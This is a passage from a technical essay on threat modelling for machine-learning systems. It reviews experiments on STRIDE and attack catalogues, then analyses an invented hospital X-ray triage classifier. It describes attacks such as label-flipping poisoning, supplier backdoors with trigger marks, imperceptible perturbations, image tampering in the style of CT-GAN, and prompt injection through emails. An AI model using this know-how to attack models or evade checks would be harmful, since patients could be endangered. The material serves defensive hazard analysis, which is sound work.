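The formula still gives 60, so the analysts would believe they had missed 18 threats when they had missed 46. Most of the threats on both lists are well known, which makes the lists look more thorough than they are. The estimate also can't account for an attack that neither group could have found, perhaps because nobody has invented it yet.

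Other problems can make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count the links in a set of documents by searching for citations by label and citations by name. Authors need only one of these, so the two searches found few of the same links. That tends to inflate the estimate, although there was no true count to check it against. STRIDE and ATLAS may have a weaker version of this problem, since each is good at finding threats the other misses. False threats also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If one list had no false threats and a quarter of the entries on the other were false, the estimate would be a third too high.

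Analysts can't tell from the result which of these errors they have made. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, while a separate program kept the true count. Two types of log passed through equipment that Theodoro shut down at the same moment, so they lost many of the same records. With those logs alone, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. Adding a different kind of evidence, the state of the system after the agents had finished, raised this to 269 of 277 runs. In separate simulations, the interval could be badly wrong but hardly any wider than usual.

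The two groups listing threats should have different sources as well as different members. Engineers who know the product could work from the diagram while security specialists go through the catalogue, with neither group seeing the other's list until the end. The estimate would still be rough, but the groups would be less likely to miss the same threats.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, explain that the estimate helps a team decide whether to keep inspecting. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the method to hazards listed by two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Midway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 46 and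 40 hazards, with 22 in common. Together they had found 64, and the estimated total was 83.6. By the end, they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Together they had found 46, and the estimated total was 46.9, which suggests that only one hazard was missing.

That last figure is probably too optimistic. Both contractors used checklists, experience from similar projects and the same method, HAZOP, in which engineers ask what would happen if each part of a design did not behave as intended. They could easily have missed the same hazards. The estimate also fell partly because the ministry had dropped some optional features. Without those features, the midway estimate would have been 67.5.

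Matching the entries also required judgement. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. Such decisions can change the estimate a lot. In the invented case, matching 15 threats instead of 12 would reduce the estimated number of missing threats from 18 to 9.

A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but analysts shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low. They also can't use it to identify the missing threats or to determine whether any of them could injure someone. The ministry found comparing the contractors' lists more useful than the estimate. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation, so the ministry was able to tell the winner about some of the hazards it might have missed.

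## What experiments show about missed threats

Researchers can count missed threats in an experiment instead of estimating them. Several groups have done this for STRIDE, mostly with students. There seems to be no similar count for catalogue lookup, and no experiment that compares the two methods on a system that uses machine learning. The existing experiments cover narrower questions, such as how much analysts overlook when they work from a list, and what a catalogue adds once they know the assets.

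### Overlooking threats that are in the book

Scandariato and colleagues published the first measurements of STRIDE, taken over three years with 57 master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams on a system that a newspaper publisher uses to produce and sell digital editions. They had three lectures, about 50 pages of documentation and the threat trees from Microsoft's reference book. Each team drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the system, applied STRIDE to it, and wrote up the threats it found. This took an average of 25 person-hours per team.

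Two of the researchers then went through the leaves of the threat trees, which are the most specific threats, and decided that about 60 applied to the publisher's system. The researchers counted how many of these each team had illustrated with a correct example.

| | Correct | Missed | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 | 81% | 36% |
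| Team with the most correct threats | 53 | 2 | 15 | 78% | 96% |
| Team with the fewest | 8 | 52 | 7 | 53% | 13% |

Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but they missed almost two thirds of those they should have found. Mean recall would be lower without the best team, since the other nine averaged 29%. The best team drew the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and reported the most wrong threats. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats, so more time didn't seem to help.

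Scandariato and colleagues looked for specific threats that teams repeatedly missed in the two categories with the most omissions, and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. Denial of service had the most omissions, with nearly three threats missed for each one found. This weakness is serious for hazard analysts because the missing insulin dose and the blocked shut-off signal at the chemical reactor are both cases of denial of service. Repudiation, where the teams reported about as many wrong threats as right ones, is much less likely to injure anyone.

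The students also didn't realise how many threats they had missed, which the researchers noticed when discussing the results with them at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, so a team that finds threat modelling easy may have less reason to trust its list.

The 36% is the share of threats the students found from a reference list, not the share of all threats that STRIDE can find. The list consisted of the leaves of STRIDE's own threat trees, so the students missed threats that were in the material they had been given. Someone using a catalogue such as ATLAS could skip relevant entries in the same way. Writing down a verdict for every entry might prevent this, but the students only had to write up the threats they found. Even that took about half their time, so some teams may have noticed threats without reporting them.

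The experiment also can't show how many threats were missing from the trees. Scandariato and colleagues accepted a threat as correct only if they could clearly relate it to a leaf, so they would have had to mark a real threat wrong if no tree contained it. The freedom to find such threats is one of the main reasons to start from the system.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the publisher's system and then analysed it. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, up from 14, and the work took almost three times as long. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. Low recall seems to occur in systems with defences as well as those without, though four teams are too few for a firm conclusion and only one researcher marked their reports.

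The third year also suggests what STRIDE adds to unaided thinking. Before the analysis, the researchers asked the four teams to write requirements for authentication and authorisation. All four neglected authentication and assumed that the system could already identify its users. After using STRIDE, they also considered how customers could tell that they were dealing with the real publisher, and they proposed time limits on sessions and monitoring for suspicious logins. By then the teams had spent many more hours on the system, which may explain some of the improvement. For the glucose system, the equivalent of checking the publisher's identity would be to ask how the pump can verify that a dose comes from the real app.

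### Examining elements or interactions

Per-interaction STRIDE should find more of the threats that exist only between components than per-element STRIDE does, but Shostack had written that the two methods lead to the same number of threats.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested this with 110 master's students in 27 teams. The teams had four hours in a supervised lab to analyse a home-monitoring system. Its sensors send readings such as smoke and temperature to a gateway in the house, which passes them to a cloud service that alerts the owner.

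One of the researchers wrote a separate reference list for each team, based on that team's own diagram. This was fair to teams that had drawn the system differently, but a threat to something a team had left out of its diagram could hardly count as missed.

| Average per team | Per element (14 teams) | Per interaction (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Missed threats | 8.8 | 11.8 |
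| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 62% | 49% |

The percentages are averages of the teams' own scores, so they don't follow exactly from the counts. Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. Per-interaction analysis had the lower recall, although it was expected to find more threats. If the two variants were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments (p = 0.028).

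The most likely explanations are that the larger per-interaction table is harder to navigate and that its examples of threats are less extensive. Tampering and denial of service also take up a smaller share of it, and the per-element teams found significantly more correct threats in both categories. Their recall for denial of service was 55%, compared with 34% for the per-interaction teams. An analyst who knew the larger table well might do better with it than these students did after four hours of lectures, so the results don't show that interactions are the wrong thing to examine.

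The recall of 62% isn't comparable with the 36% in the earlier experiment, because each team's reference list contained about 23 threats, down from about 60, and the students used a newer version of STRIDE.

The teams did best on data flows that cross a trust boundary. They made more mistakes about processes and data stores, and the insider threats they reported were often unrealistic. Tuma and Scandariato point out that finding a real way to tamper with a data store inside the system takes more knowledge of security, because the analyst has to work out how the attacker gets past the access controls. The flipped labels at the solar plant are a threat of this kind, since the attacker has to be on Lightsource's own platform. Teams like these might well have concentrated on the link from the plant and missed the flipped labels.

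Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment in 2022 with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who had about two hours. Precision was 40% for the per-element teams and 43% for the per-interaction teams, which wasn't a significant difference. The researchers also tested whether the two variants were equivalent, defined as differing by no more than five percentage points, but the data didn't establish that either. This isn't surprising with 22 teams whose precision ranged from 0% to 87%.

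Part of the drop in precision came from the marking, which counted a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, and one team had 63 wrong threats and seven correct ones. More importantly, Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure recall, so the first experiment is still the only evidence for the one clear difference it found.

### Finding the threats that matter most

Every threat counts equally in all these figures, but a hazard analyst would rather find one threat that could make a truck's brakes fail than ten threats to a customer's privacy.

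In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues took the importance of threats into account. They worked with a multinational truck and bus maker, where staff carry out threat analysis every day, and a smaller developer of self-driving technology, where the participants were mostly novices in security. Two of the 15 participants were students who only observed. In each company, one team used ordinary per-element STRIDE and another used a variant that puts risk first.

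The ordinary team ranks its threats at the end. The risk-first team first lists the assets on the diagram and rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. It then follows each important asset from its source to its destination, and skips the kinds of threat that wouldn't damage anything it rated highly.

The truck company's system lets a driver use a phone app to download new software and install it on one of the truck's control units. In the researchers' illustration, the integrity of that software matters a lot, while its confidentiality and availability matter little. The team can therefore skip information disclosure and denial of service and spend its time on ways of corrupting the software. The other company analysed a simulator that tests self-driving components by feeding them artificial sensor data.

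| Priority of correct threats | Truck company: STRIDE | Risk-first | Found by both | Self-driving company: STRIDE | Risk-first | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 | 40 | 32 | 14 |

The STRIDE and risk-first teams found correct threats at about the same rate per hour, but the risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones. At the truck company, the risk-first team found every high-priority threat that the STRIDE team did, plus four more. The six threats that only the STRIDE team found were medium or low priority. The risk-first team had either skipped those places because it had already examined similar ones, or decided that the attack wasn't feasible. At the self-driving company, the risk-first team found 11 high-priority threats that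 the STRIDE team missed, and missed two that the STRIDE team found.

This is the best evidence so far for Peterson's position against Shostack's, at least when analysts want to find the threats with the worst consequences. Hazard analysts could rate the assets more easily than most security teams, because they start from losses.

The evidence is thin because there were only four teams, and some of the difference could come from the people in them. At the truck company, the risk-first team had four members and took 5 hours 10 minutes, while the STRIDE team had three and took 3 hours 50 minutes. Extra effort can't be the whole explanation, though, because at the self-driving company the risk-first team took over an hour less than the STRIDE team. The researchers assigned the final priorities and checked unclear cases with the companies. They rated importance for security, which may not match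 the danger to people on the road.

A risk-first analysis also depends heavily on its first ratings. When the novice STRIDE team ranked its own threats, only 32% of its rankings agreed with the researchers', compared with 73% for the STRIDE team at the truck company. Suppose a team working on the glucose system rated the model's confidentiality as unimportant because a stolen model injures nobody. It would then skip model theft, even though a stolen copy can help an attacker prepare adversarial inputs.

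At each company, two teams examined the same system in the same week, and no more than half of either team's threats appeared on the other's list. The capture-recapture formula uses this overlap to estimate the total number of threats. At the truck company, the teams found 12 and 13 threats, with 6 in common, so the estimated total is 12 × 13 / 6 = 26, of which the teams together found 19. The self-driving company's system would have about 91, of which they found 58. Among high-priority threats alone, the teams missed an estimated none at the truck company and five or six at the self-driving company. These estimates could be too low because all four teams used some form of STRIDE and could have missed the same threats, or too high because the two variants steered them towards different threats, which reduces the overlap. The estimate of none at the truck company is particularly weak because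 it comes from only eight threats.

### Giving analysts a catalogue

Researchers working with SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, have tested what a catalogue adds when analysing a remotely operated airport tower. Controllers in a distant centre guide aircraft using pictures from cameras and other sensors at the airport, so an attacker who altered those pictures could contribute to a collision.

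The participants had two days to list threats to the tower and choose security controls. They used the same risk assessment method throughout, but the catalogue varied.

| | Air traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security |
| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |

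The first group was 18 master's students working in pairs. Five pairs used the air traffic catalogue and four used the general one. Independent industry experts rated the quality of the pairs' results and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two catalogues, though the students considered the air traffic catalogue more useful. A list with 19 times as many threats did not lead to visibly better work, but a study of nine pairs could easily miss a moderate difference.

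The second group consisted of 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies, who worked alone. Nine of them had a background in security. The researchers gave a catalogue to four of those nine and to all six of the others.

Among the professionals with a security background, those with a catalogue received better ratings than those without, for both threats (p = 0.02) and controls (p = 0.03). This suggests that catalogues can help experienced analysts as well as beginners. But the comparison is between groups of four and five people, so one or two unusually good or bad analysts could have had a large effect on the result.

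The researchers also tested whether a catalogue could make up for a lack of security expertise. They compared the six professionals who had a catalogue but no security background with the five who had the background but no catalogue. The tests showed neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence, so the question remains open. It matters to many makers of medical devices, whose safety engineers may have to look for threats without a security specialist.

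The scoring limits how well the experiment measures missed threats. Three experts rated each set of results from "bad" to "excellent", mainly on whether the threats were specific to the tower and significant for it. Someone who listed five serious, specific threats could have received the top rating while omitting dozens of others. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, and they seem to have expected more of the professionals than of the students.

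The researchers had also done an asset analysis beforehand and given it to every participant. Some participants had only this analysis, while others also had a catalogue. The result therefore supports adding a catalogue to an analysis of the system, but it doesn't show how well a catalogue works on its own.

One participant, a professional who had no catalogue, remarked that colleagues nearby who were searching the general one got lost in its pages and kept coming back with the same two or three items. This suggests why a longer list may not help. ATLAS is shorter, but an analyst who only browses it could probably have the same problem.

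### Systems with generative AI

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well analysts find attacks on machine learning in a system that uses language models. None of the researchers discussed above set out to test this. A small company in Germany uses the system to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports for those customers. The system's data flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities.

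The researchers themselves applied three published methods to the parts of the system that involve language models. All three start from a diagram and then use a stored set of threats:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn has lists of attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds assets such as prompts and pre-trained models to the diagram. Its software draws on outside sources, including ATLAS.

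The reference list was an earlier edition of OWASP's top ten for language model applications. One of its ten categories didn't apply to the system.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
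| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, an obvious danger for a system that reads strangers' emails. The miss may be partly a matter of naming, because the method did find evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change how the model behaves. That is close to prompt injection, but they matched threats to OWASP's categories conservatively and didn't count it. An analyst who had written "a customer's email could manipulate the model" would have identified the threat without naming it, but might not have known how easy the attack is or how to defend against it.

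The company buys its language models as a service from Microsoft, so a compromised supplier is a real possibility. Yet none of the methods let analysts draw a third-party library or a packaged software component, and none listed threats for them. ThreatFinderAI drew on ATLAS, which has several entries on supply chain attacks, but still produced no such threat. Analysts who consult a catalogue only for the elements on their diagram will miss entries about anything they haven't drawn. Someone who read all of ATLAS would have found the supply chain entries.

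The diagrams also did not show what people do with the output. An arrow shows the finished report going to the customer, but nothing on the drawing indicates whether anyone checks it first or what happens if it is wrong. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to mark who is responsible for checking a model's output and where relying on it too much becomes dangerous. The glucose system's diagram has the same gap, because the arrow from app to patient looks the same whether the patient questions the dose or injects whatever the screen displays.

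Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and rated the three methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests developers can build such a system without thinking of its best-known weakness. But the developers hadn't applied any of the methods themselves, so their ratings don't show how many threats they would have found.

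These results can't show which way of listing threats is more complete, because the reference list was a catalogue. An analyst who simply went down OWASP's list would have considered all nine categories, while one who found a serious threat specific to this company, such as a flaw in how it matches emails to customers, would have got no credit for it. The study is therefore better evidence of the threats that diagrams miss than of those that catalogues miss.

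Adamov and colleagues avoided this problem by using applications with planted flaws. One is a mock bank with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates STRIDE threats from a diagram, covered 35 of the 63 but none of those ten. A tool that uses a language model and draws on ATLAS and OWASP's lists covered all ten in its best runs. Both tools started from the same diagrams, so the diagrams can't explain the whole difference. But the tools differ in far more than their lists of threats, so this comparison doesn't show how much the catalogues contributed. It also doesn't show that a person using STRIDE would miss all ten, since a person might look at the chat window and wonder what a malicious customer could type into it.

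There is some evidence from privacy research that system analysis can find threats missing from a stored list. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) combined system analysis with a review of around 60 research papers on privacy in generative AI. LINDDUN is a counterpart of STRIDE for privacy, with seven types of threat and its own threat trees. For the system analysis, three researchers drew a data flow diagram of a chatbot for human resources departments and analysed it with LINDDUN. Two industry practitioners then reviewed the threats they found.

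The team found threats it considered new in both the chatbot and the papers. It revised three of LINDDUN's seven threat types and added 100 examples to the framework's stored knowledge. However, researchers who specialise in threat modelling analysed the chatbot, and an ordinary development team might have found far fewer threats. Liao and colleagues were also trying to build a better list, not to find out which of the two routes misses more threats.

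### The comparison that is missing

There appears to be no published experiment that directly compares STRIDE with ATLAS lookup. Such a test would give one group of analysts STRIDE and a diagram of an AI system, give another group ATLAS and a description of the same system, allow both equal time, and count the threats each group missed. Without that test, the share of threats an ATLAS lookup finds is unknown. It would be a mistake to compare the 36% for STRIDE with an assumption that lookup finds nearly everything in the catalogue, because the students who scored 36% also had a catalogue.

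The hardest part of such an experiment would be compiling the reference list of threats. A list based on threat trees or OWASP's categories favours participants who have used the same source. Planted flaws are fairer, provided that the ideas for them don't all come from ATLAS. Some flaws should depend on the particular system's design, like the unsigned labels at the solar plant, and others should come from research that a conventional engineer wouldn't know. For hazard analysis, the researchers would also have to record which flaws could lead to an injury, since a method could find most of the threats and miss the dangerous ones.

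They would also need many teams. In the first STRIDE experiment, ten teams with the same training and book had recalls from 13% to 96%. The gap between per-element and per-interaction analysis was only 13 percentage points, and detecting it took 27 teams. If the gap between STRIDE and ATLAS is similar, a company might gain more from a better team, or a second one, than from changing its method.

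## One X-ray system analysed both ways, from threats to hazards

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to move urgent chest X-rays up its radiologists' reading queue. Analysing this system with STRIDE, and then with Microsoft's catalogue of eleven attacks, shows what each method contributes to a hazard analysis. Because the system is invented, the example can't show how often real analysts would miss a threat.

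Such a system can get urgent X-rays reported sooner. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million X-rays using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. Radiologists reported a collapsed lung after 80 minutes on average when they took X-rays in order of arrival, and after 36 minutes when a classifier sorted the queue. But the longest wait for a collapsed lung rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 (nearly 20 hours), because the classifier missed 18% of collapsed lungs and some of those X-rays went to the end of the queue.

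The main hazard is therefore an urgent case placed low without an alert. The loss is a patient's injury or death from delayed treatment. The simulation involved no attacker, but an attacker could cause the same hazard on purpose.

### Thirteen flows and eighty questions

The diagram has four external entities: the scanner, a partner hospital that sends X-rays for reading, the company that supplies a pre-trained model, and the radiologist. It also has four processes. Intake checks and files incoming X-rays, and the classifier rates their urgency. The worklist service sorts the queue and alerts the radiologist to life-threatening findings. The training job adapts the supplier's model to the hospital's own X-rays and retrains it periodically. The three data stores are the image archive, the training set and the model registry, which keeps every version of the model.

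| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanner | Intake | New X-rays |
| 2 | Partner hospital | Intake | X-rays for this hospital to read |
| 3 | Intake | Image archive | Checked X-rays |
| 4 | Image archive | Classifier | X-rays to rate |
| 5 | Model registry | Classifier | The current model |
| 6 | Classifier | Worklist service | Urgency ratings |
| 7 | Image archive | Worklist service | X-rays to display |
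| 8 | Worklist service | Radiologist | The sorted queue, X-rays and alerts |
| 9 | Radiologist | Worklist service | Reports and corrected ratings |
| 10 | Worklist service | Training set | X-rays labelled with the corrected ratings |
| 11 | Training set | Training job | Labelled X-rays |
| 12 | Model supplier | Training job | The pre-trained model |
| 13 | Training job | Model registry | New versions of the model |

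The STRIDE table gives 80 questions, with two for each of the four external entities, six for each of the four processes, and three for each of the three stores and 13 flows. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service account for 20 each, spoofing and repudiation for eight each, and elevation of privilege for four. The information disclosure questions matter for patients' privacy, but reading data does not by itself move any patient down the queue.

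Flow 10 in the diagram carries the radiologists' corrections back to the training set. An attacker who could tamper with it might flip the labels, so that X-rays of collapsed lungs arrive marked "routine". Nobody would come to harm that day, because a radiologist has already read those X-rays. But after the next retraining, perhaps weeks later, the classifier might rate similar X-rays as routine, and the worklist service would put them near the end of the queue.

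A radiologist could also enter false corrections through flow 9, so it is useful to ask, under repudiation, whether the hospital could prove that a radiologist made a correction they denied making. The denial wouldn't delay anyone's diagnosis, but without a reliable log, the hospital couldn't separate the false corrections from the honest ones and might have to discard them all.

Tampering with the model registry produces a different threat. Suppose the hospital replaced version 3 of its model because that version often missed collapsed lungs in X-rays taken at the bedside. An attacker who can change which version the registry marks as current can bring version 3 back. The attacker doesn't have to build anything, and the file will pass a signature check because the hospital made it. Marshall and colleagues ask teams whether they can return to an earlier version of a model after someone has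 poisoned the training data. Hospitals should be able to do this, but it means keeping old models where an attacker may be able to reach them.

The diagram also shows that the classifier and the radiologist receive the X-ray by separate routes, flows 4 and 7. An attacker on flow 4 could swap in a healthy person's X-ray. The classifier would correctly rate that image as routine, and no human would see the swapped image. When the radiologist eventually opened the patient's case, the real X-ray would appear on the screen, and the only visible sign of a problem would be the delay.

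Finally, denial of service on flow 6 would stop the ratings from reaching the worklist service. The effect depends on how that service treats an unrated X-ray. If it sorts by arrival time, the hospital returns to its old queue. If it treats "no rating" as "not urgent", every new emergency goes to the end of the list. A programmer may have chosen between these without consulting a radiologist.

### The eleven attacks on the same system

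A lookup of Microsoft's eleven attacks gives these verdicts.

| Attack | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perturbation | Applies | The classifier rates whatever image it receives |
| 2. Poisoning | Applies | The hospital keeps adding to the training set |
| 3. Model inversion | Insiders only | An attacker has to see the ratings, and outsiders don't |
| 4. Membership inference | Insiders only | Same reason |
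| 5. Model stealing | Insiders only | Same reason |
| 6. Reprogramming | Does not apply | Outsiders can't use the classifier for jobs of their own |
| 7. Physical-world examples | Unknown | Nobody has tested whether an object on the patient's chest can mislead the classifier |
| 8. Malicious provider | Does not apply | The supplier never gets the retrained model back |
| 9. Supply chain | Applies | The hospital downloads a model |
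| 10. Backdoor | Applies | The hospital didn't train that model from scratch |
| 11. Software dependencies | Applies | Every process runs on other people's software |

Several of these verdicts rely on the diagram. The list doesn't include who can see the ratings. An analyst learns this from the diagram, where no arrow takes the ratings back to the partner hospital or the supplier.

Membership inference leads to no physical hazard here, because it doesn't change any X-ray, label or rating. The hazard analyst can pass the threat to the hospital's privacy staff. Model stealing is harder to rule out. Marshall and colleagues note that an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare altered inputs offline, so the hospital would have no suspicious traffic to detect. The attacker may not need to steal the model if the supplier sells the same pre-trained one to other hospitals, although an X-ray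 prepared using that model might not mislead the retrained one.

The list helps most with perturbation and backdoors. STRIDE's question about tampering is unlikely to make an analyst think of changes too small to see. Such a change can keep an X-ray from the top of the queue, so that the radiologist finds an obvious collapsed lung hours late.

STRIDE's questions can give false reassurance about the backdoor. They lead the analyst to check whether someone could impersonate the supplier, whether the supplier could deny what it sent, and whether someone could alter the model in transit along flow 12. But a dishonest supplier can send a rigged model under its own name, and the model may arrive unaltered. Radiographers place small lead letters on chest X-rays to mark left and right, so the trigger could be an unusual letter shape that nobody would notice. Marshall and colleagues recommend training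 sensitive models in-house. This hospital retrains its model in-house but starts from the supplier's version, and a backdoor may survive the retraining, so in-house training is not enough to rule out the threat.

### How an altered X-ray gets in

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record in a column whether the attacker misuses the system in the ordinary technical sense. They answer no for perturbation, because the attacker submits an altered image just as a legitimate user submits a normal one. Shostack, on Shostack + Friends, called this column a "poster child" for drawing diagrams, since his own sketch had shown that the attacker needs permission to write to the archive. He also counted altering the image as tampering, which is ordinary misuse.

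This hospital's diagram supports Shostack but also shows ways around the archive's permissions.

| Where the attacker alters the X-ray | What the attacker needs | Who receives the altered X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Image archive | Permission to write to it | Classifier and radiologist |
| Flow 1, from the scanner | A device or program on the connection | Classifier and radiologist |
| Flow 2, from the partner hospital | A position at the partner hospital, or access to its systems | Classifier and radiologist |
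| Flow 4, to the classifier | Access to the hospital's internal network | Classifier only |

Shostack is right in the first case. The attacker changes the X-ray on flow 1, before it reaches the archive, and intake then files the altered version with its own permission. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that this is practical. In a covert test at a working hospital, they connected a device to a CT scanner, then intercepted and altered its scans. Scandariato and colleagues explain that STRIDE analysts write down their security assumptions while drawing the diagram and later use them to discard threats. An analyst who assumed that nobody could get onto the hospital's internal network would have discarded tampering with flow 1 before considering it.

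Flow 2 comes closest to the case Siva Kumar and colleagues had in mind. Staff at the partner hospital are allowed to send X-rays, so one of them could submit an altered image without breaking any access rule at the receiving hospital. The published precondition is therefore wrong for three of the four places and nearly right for Flow 2, but an analyst can't tell from the list which place it fits.

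Mirsky and colleagues also show why the kind of alteration matters. They trained a model to add or remove convincing signs of lung cancer, rather than make changes that a person couldn't see, then asked three radiologists to diagnose a mixture of altered and genuine scans. The radiologists found cancer in 99% of the scans where the model had added it, and declared 94% of the patients healthy where the model had removed it. Even after learning about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with cancer added and 87% of those with cancer removed.

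An attack like that leads to another hazard, in which the radiologist reads an image that doesn't show the patient's real condition. Moving that image up the queue wouldn't help. Mirsky and colleagues tested three-dimensional CT scans, so the success rates may not carry over to chest X-rays, but a hospital should treat the hazard as real.

### From threats to hazards

| Found by | Threat | Hazard |
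|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | Flipped labels in the correction flow | After retraining, urgent cases placed low without an alert |
| Diagram only | An old model restored in the registry | Urgent cases of the kind it misses placed low without an alert |
| Diagram only | An X-ray swapped on its way to the classifier | One urgent case placed low without an alert |
| List only | An X-ray with changes too small to see | One urgent case placed low without an alert |
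| List only | A backdoored model from the supplier | Any urgent case with the trigger placed low without an alert |
| Both | The supplier's model altered on its way to the hospital | Urgent cases placed low without an alert |
| Both | A bug in the software that intake uses to open files | Depends on what the attacker does next, but could include altered X-rays |
| Both | A flood of false emergencies | Real emergencies waiting behind false ones |

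The flood comes from one of Microsoft's variants of perturbation, in which the attacker produces so many false alarms that staff can't pick out the real ones. An analyst using STRIDE would find it by asking how someone could deny service at the worklist service. Baltruschat and colleagues found a similar effect without an attacker. As they let the classifier raise more false alarms, sorting the queue eventually brought almost no benefit, because nearly every X-ray counted as urgent.

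The table makes the division look firmer than it is. "Poisoning" is on the list, so an analyst using it would ask about training data. But its examples are a website that supplies data on oil prices and antivirus software that someone submits as malware. Neither would lead the analyst to consider a radiologist correcting a rating, though Marshall and colleagues' separate question about training on "user-supplied inputs" probably would. Similarly, an analyst who had read about backdoors could have thought of one while looking at the supplier on the diagram. The old model is a clearer case, since none of the eleven attacks resembles it.

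The threats also differ in how many patients they could affect. A swapped X-ray endangers one patient, whereas flipped labels endanger everyone with a similar condition for as long as the hospital uses the retrained model. Neither Siva Kumar and colleagues' list nor STRIDE gives the number of patients at risk. The analyst finds it by following the arrows from the point of attack to the worklist and checking whether they pass through the training job.

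### Filling in the hazard record

Safety engineers record hazards in a log. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, English standards require one for digital health products. The log lists the hazards, their potential clinical impact, the controls and a final assessment of the risk. In one *Clinical Safety Case Report*, for a standard on personalised care plans, the log also has a field for potential causes, where a threat belongs.

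A cause is specific enough to help someone choose a control when it gives the place in the system, the mechanism, the precondition, and the effect on the output. An entry that reads only "cyberattack" is too vague for that. The following entry is for an X-ray that someone alters at the partner hospital.

| Field | From STRIDE and the diagram | From the eleven attacks | Completed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
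| Place | The exact flow or store | Nothing | Flow 2 |
| Mechanism | A category, such as tampering | A particular technique | Changes too small to see make the classifier misread the X-ray |
| Precondition | Who can reach that place | What the attacker must know about the model | Someone can send X-rays from the partner hospital and has a similar model to practise on |
| Effect on output | Where the wrong output goes next | What kind of wrong output to expect | The rating is "routine", so the worklist service places the case low and sends no alert |

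Each method leaves gaps that the other fills. An engineer using STRIDE alone would record the mechanism only as tampering with the X-ray, and might respond by encrypting the connection. That wouldn't stop an attacker inside the partner hospital from altering the X-ray before the software encrypts it. An engineer using the list alone would have a good description of the technique but wouldn't know where to put a control.

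The last field connects the threat to the hazard. A wrong rating becomes dangerous because the worklist service uses it both to sort the X-rays and to decide whether to send an alert, so one error defeats both protections. An engineer who sees this in the record might add a second check that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as letting the doctor who ordered the X-ray mark it as urgent.

Neither method determines the clinical impact, so the hospital needs a doctor who can judge how long a patient with a collapsed lung can safely wait.

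### Should the analysis start with losses instead?

Five of the eight threats lead to the same hazard, described in nearly the same words. A sixth does too if the attacker changes what the classifier learned before the classifier arrived. This overlap may be a reason to start the analysis from the hazard.

Young and Leveson make this argument for security in general in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They want analysts to begin with losses, as in their STPA-Sec method, and to consider threats only near the end. The list of losses is short, and designers control their own system but know little about who might attack it. If designers keep the system out of a dangerous state, it matters much less whether an attacker, a bug or a tired employee was pushing it there.

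For the X-ray system, the analyst starts from a patient dying because treatment came too late. The worklist service places each X-ray in the queue, and this is the action to control. It is unsafe if the service places an urgent case low, leaves out an alert, or updates the order too late. An obvious constraint is that no X-ray may wait longer than a set time, whatever its rating.

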